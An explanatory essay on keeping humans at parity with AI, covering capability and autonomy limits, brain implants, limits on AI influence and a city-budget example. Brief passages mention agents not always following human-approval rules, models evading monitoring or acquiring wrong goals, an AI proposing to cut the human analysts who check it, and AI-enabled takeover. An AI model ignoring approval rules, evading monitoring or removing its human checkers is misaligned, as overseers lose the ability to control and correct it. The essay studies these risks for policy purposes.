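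So far companies have mostly made promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September six of them signed a White House accord containing voluntary safety commitments. Meanwhile Anthropic has kept building stronger models. In December it published scores for three unreleased models, and the November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic had promised to slow down, not to stop, so this didn't break its promise. But nobody outside the company can tell how much faster it would have gone without that promise.

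#### Where is "human level"?

A limit at human level is hard to define because an AI's abilities vary so much between fields. If a skilled professional scored 100 in every field, an AI might score 300 in mathematics, 200 in programming, 100 in forecasting, 60 in research judgment and 10 in running a building site.

| AI must not pass people in... | Is this AI over the limit? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
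| Any field | Yes | The rule would also ban pocket calculators |
| Every field | No | Its mathematics could reach 30,000 as long as it stayed bad at running building sites |
| The average of all fields | Yes, with an average of 134 | Without mathematics, the average is 92.5 and the AI is under the limit |
| Fields that bring power, such as persuasion, strategy, hacking and AI research | It depends on tests in those fields | Someone has to choose the fields and keep the tests honest |

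The last rule seems the most sensible, because people don't need to match AI at algebra to have equal power. But it still depends on good tests. One popular measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the hours a person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of this length with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80%. The benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If benchmarks suggested that AI could do eight hours of work, OpenAI's data would suggest about 15 minutes. A one-hour limit would then have been broken long ago according to the benchmarks, but would still be some way off according to OpenAI's data.

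Developers have started to argue about measures too. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks for rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss could therefore block GPT-4.5 but allow o3, the more capable model.

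Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He also says a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models pick up the wrong goals. He would also track how capable models are overall after training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

A limit on computing power is easier to check, because training needs large numbers of chips. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply at that threshold. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

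The time available to agree on a measure may be short. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An improvement that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate now takes less than eight months. This loss reflects only how well code is predicted, so it is weak evidence about skills such as persuasion.

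#### Limits on autonomy

Governments and companies could also restrict what AI does without a person's approval, instead of limiting its capabilities. An agent might be free to draft a contract but need permission to sign it. Many coding agents already ask before they run risky commands.

Requiring human approval slows work down. If an agent needs six approvals for each hour of work, and each takes five minutes, a one-hour job takes 90 minutes. A rival who skips the approvals finishes sooner, and so does an employee who approves everything without reading it. Limits on autonomy are less burdensome than limits on training and easier to tailor to a particular danger, but they depend on people paying attention and on agents following the rules, which OpenAI's agents have not always done.

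Neither kind of limit controls the number of agents, so parity between populations would also need a limit on the total computing power that agents use.

### Raising human capability

People could instead try to keep up with AI. This needs no treaty, and most of what it involves would be worth doing anyway. Its weakness is that people learn more slowly than AI improves. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. A student takes about that long to finish a computer science degree.

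Schools and employers could teach people in weeks, rather than years, to use AI without giving up their judgment. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares one set of lessons with the patterns of disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude. The lessons match the patterns of distorted beliefs, values and actions fairly well, but cover less of emotional attachment and reliance. The comparison is only a mapping made afterwards, and its author acknowledges the risk of seeing a fit in hindsight. Nobody has shown that learning how AI works makes people less likely to treat it as an authority or a friend.

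AI tools improve people's abilities much faster. *Agentic Inequality* cites several studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most, but doubts that this would continue once agents run whole business processes with little human input. It suggests designing agents to explain their reasoning and build up their users' skills.

Chess shows that a human partner can stop being useful as machines improve. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner in an ordinary game. A person with an AI tool can match an independent AI only as long as she contributes something the AI lacks. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a team can be very productive even if its human member has stopped using her own judgment.

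#### Brain implants

Some people hope to close the gap by joining brains to computers. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* contrasts Musk's vision of humans and machines becoming one with the first Neuralink patient's ability to move a cursor with his mind.

Brain implants have produced impressive medical results, but none yet makes a healthy person a better strategist or scientist. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles. He has used his implant independently every day for two years and works full time, but the implant restores speech, which almost everyone else already has.

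Few people have brain implants. About 120 patients in China had one in November 2026, according to 脑机新声's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January, and Synchron had reported ten patients two months earlier. Together, these patients make up roughly one in 50 million people worldwide. In March 2026, China approved the first invasive device for sale, which helps people with spinal injuries grip objects through a powered glove. Doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November.

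The next steps will be slow, because surgeons shouldn't operate on the brains of healthy people when the evidence is weak. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the most advanced companies are only now moving from feasibility studies to the large trials that regulators require. Tu (2026) finds in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that the safety evidence is fragmented. Studies are small, some include the same patients, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

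Human enhancement could keep people level with AI only if AI progress slowed down. If a safe implant made everyone ten times as capable tomorrow, and AI's capability doubled every year, AI would match that gain in about three years and four months. Editing or selecting genes would take longer to help, since the children would need 20 years to grow up.

People can easily defect from this route without breaking any rule. An employer who trains beginners pays for skills that a competitor can hire away, and a student who lets AI write her essays has more free time than one who learns to write. Rich people would also get expensive enhancements first, so average human ability might keep up with AI while most people fell behind.

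### Limiting AI's access to influence

To limit the power of AI agents, governments would mostly have to keep things as they are, since AI agents have no votes and almost no property today. Legislatures could reserve votes, public offices and certain decisions for people, and forbid AI agents from owning companies or land. The main drawback is losing whatever AI could have done with more freedom, including the trade between humans and AI that Salib and Goldstein hope would keep the peace.

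A company can easily comply on paper with a rule that only people may run companies by having human directors sign whatever its AI recommends. But courts can consider who actually made the decision. EU law gives people some protection against important decisions made entirely by machines, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. A similar test could apply to ministers and judges. It would require evidence of how often they depart from the AI's advice, but a judge who agrees with a good adviser 98% of the time may still be making her own decisions.

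Governments could also tax AI profits, or give people shares in the companies that earn them. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha mentions "universal capital accounts" among the options under discussion. Who owns the assets matters as much as the size of the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but the state controls the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, and voting shares would also give them some say over the companies. AI companies and their current owners would lose the most, and any country that taxed them less would attract their business.

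#### Who would get the agents?

People could also have more influence if everyone had capable agents and the computing power to run them. *Agentic Inequality* deals with inequality among people, but it bears on parity because a balance between humanity and AI would mean little to those without agents. It distinguishes three things that decide who benefits:

- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be legal and on sale, but out of reach for someone who can't afford it or doesn't speak its language.
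- **Quality** includes intelligence, speed, reliability and temperament, and also what the agent can connect to. An agent with access to a patient's records and a clinic's calendar can book her an operation, while one without it can only tell her whom to call.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run. A property developer with 10,000 agents could flood a public consultation in which each resident has one.

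Quantity can partly make up for quality, since several weaker agents sometimes outperform a single stronger one. This works best when the agents differ, because identical agents tend to repeat one another's work.

Publishing models for anyone to download would improve availability, but whoever had the most computing power and engineers would still benefit most. *Agentic Inequality* therefore discusses "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. A government could provide these agents itself or subsidise private ones. Either approach would guarantee a minimum, but some people could still have more and better agents than others.

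More ambitious measures have greater drawbacks. Capping the power of anyone's agents could hold back innovation, and redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone. If one company supplied the public agent, citizens might become dependent on it. So far, universal basic agency has only been proposed, although several countries are considering public AI infrastructure.

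#### Could wide access be more dangerous?

Giving everyone powerful AI might make the world less safe. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that control by one person or a small group may be less dangerous. If AI can invent weapons and build better AI, everyone who has it can do the same, and defenders would have to be ready for every new kind of attack. If one person in 100 million would use such a system to kill as many people as possible, giving it to all eight billion people would mean giving it to 80 people who would use it that way.

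Preventing those attacks might require constant surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

The essay's defence of a single ruler is weaker. It holds that most people are basically decent, that competition for power is what makes rulers cruel, and that someone with absolute security and an honest superintelligent adviser would probably improve over time. No ruler has ever been in that position, so the evidence is indirect. The essay itself estimates a 1% to 10% chance that the person who gained control would be truly horrible. Even a kind ruler would need nothing from anyone, so people would have no leverage if they had misjudged the ruler or if a successor was unkind.

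The argument about weapons is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to AI above a certain level of capability. An agent could help a citizen challenge a tax bill without being able to design a virus. The essay acknowledges that wide access to weaker AI might make the world safer, and it favors a slowdown over either extreme. But it argues that any AI strong enough to counterbalance the leading systems would probably also be strong enough to be used for a takeover. If so, wide access can protect people only where governments also limit the leading systems.

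### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these measures. They would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively, partly to pay for keeping people involved in important sectors. They also want official statistics to record how much of the economy's income goes to AI, separately from labour and capital.

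Other proposals would strengthen people directly. Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative, and laws and scientific results could be required to be understandable to humans. Better forecasts could help voters predict a policy's effects. In a conditional prediction market, for example, people bet on what unemployment will be if a bill passes and, separately, if it fails, and the difference between the prices is an estimate of the bill's effect. People could also have AI delegates to argue for them.

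Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the more anyone can gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. More democracy wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a state that responds instantly to its voters is more exposed if AI-made culture changes what those voters want. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

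Proposals made since January 2025 are more specific about measuring AI than about preserving people's influence. But a stopgap that lasts 20 years is worth having if people use the time to find something better.

### One city's budget

Imagine a city that spends $2 billion a year. An AI system drafts the budget, which has 4,000 lines, and nine elected councillors vote on it. If they split the lines between them and spent ten minutes on each, every councillor would need 74 hours, so they read a summary that the AI has also written. For the past five years they have passed the draft almost unchanged.

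The council could hold the AI back by using only systems whose mistakes its own staff can still find, and by letting those systems propose spending but never move money. A stronger system might save another 1%, or $20 million a year. The head of the parks department would be tempted to consult one privately to win a bigger share of the budget, and contractors would use one to write their bids. The staff might be roughly equal in capability to the city's own AI, but not to the stronger systems used outside city hall.

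To raise its own capability, the council could hire six analysts at $150,000 each to check the draft and, each year, write one department's budget without AI. They would cost less than 0.05% of the budget, but they would be easy to cut. Sahoo describes how institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. An AI told to find savings might well propose cutting the analysts, since they are slower than it is and often agree with it.

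To limit the AI's influence, the city could require the councillors to vote on every major change and ban the AI's supplier from funding their campaigns. It could also give residents' groups the same data it has and an agent as good as its own. Then a tenants' association could find out that the draft cuts housing repairs by 8% and propose an alternative before the vote.

| Route | Who would want to defect? | Which kind of parity does it secure? |
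|---|---|---|
| Hold the AI back | Departments and contractors with better AI | Rough equality in capability between the staff and one AI system |
| Raise human capability | A mayor who wants to spend the salaries on something else | A minimum of human capability, but no fixed ratio to the AI's |
| Limit the AI's access | Councillors who approve drafts without reading them | No parity in formal influence, since only people vote, but more equal access among residents |

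The vote gives people all of the formal influence, but it means little if the councillors can't judge what they are voting on. They need the analysts to help them judge it, and the analysts need an AI that doesn't change faster than they can learn to check it. If the city buys a new system every spring and the analysts need two years to understand each one, they will always be checking a budget they don't understand.
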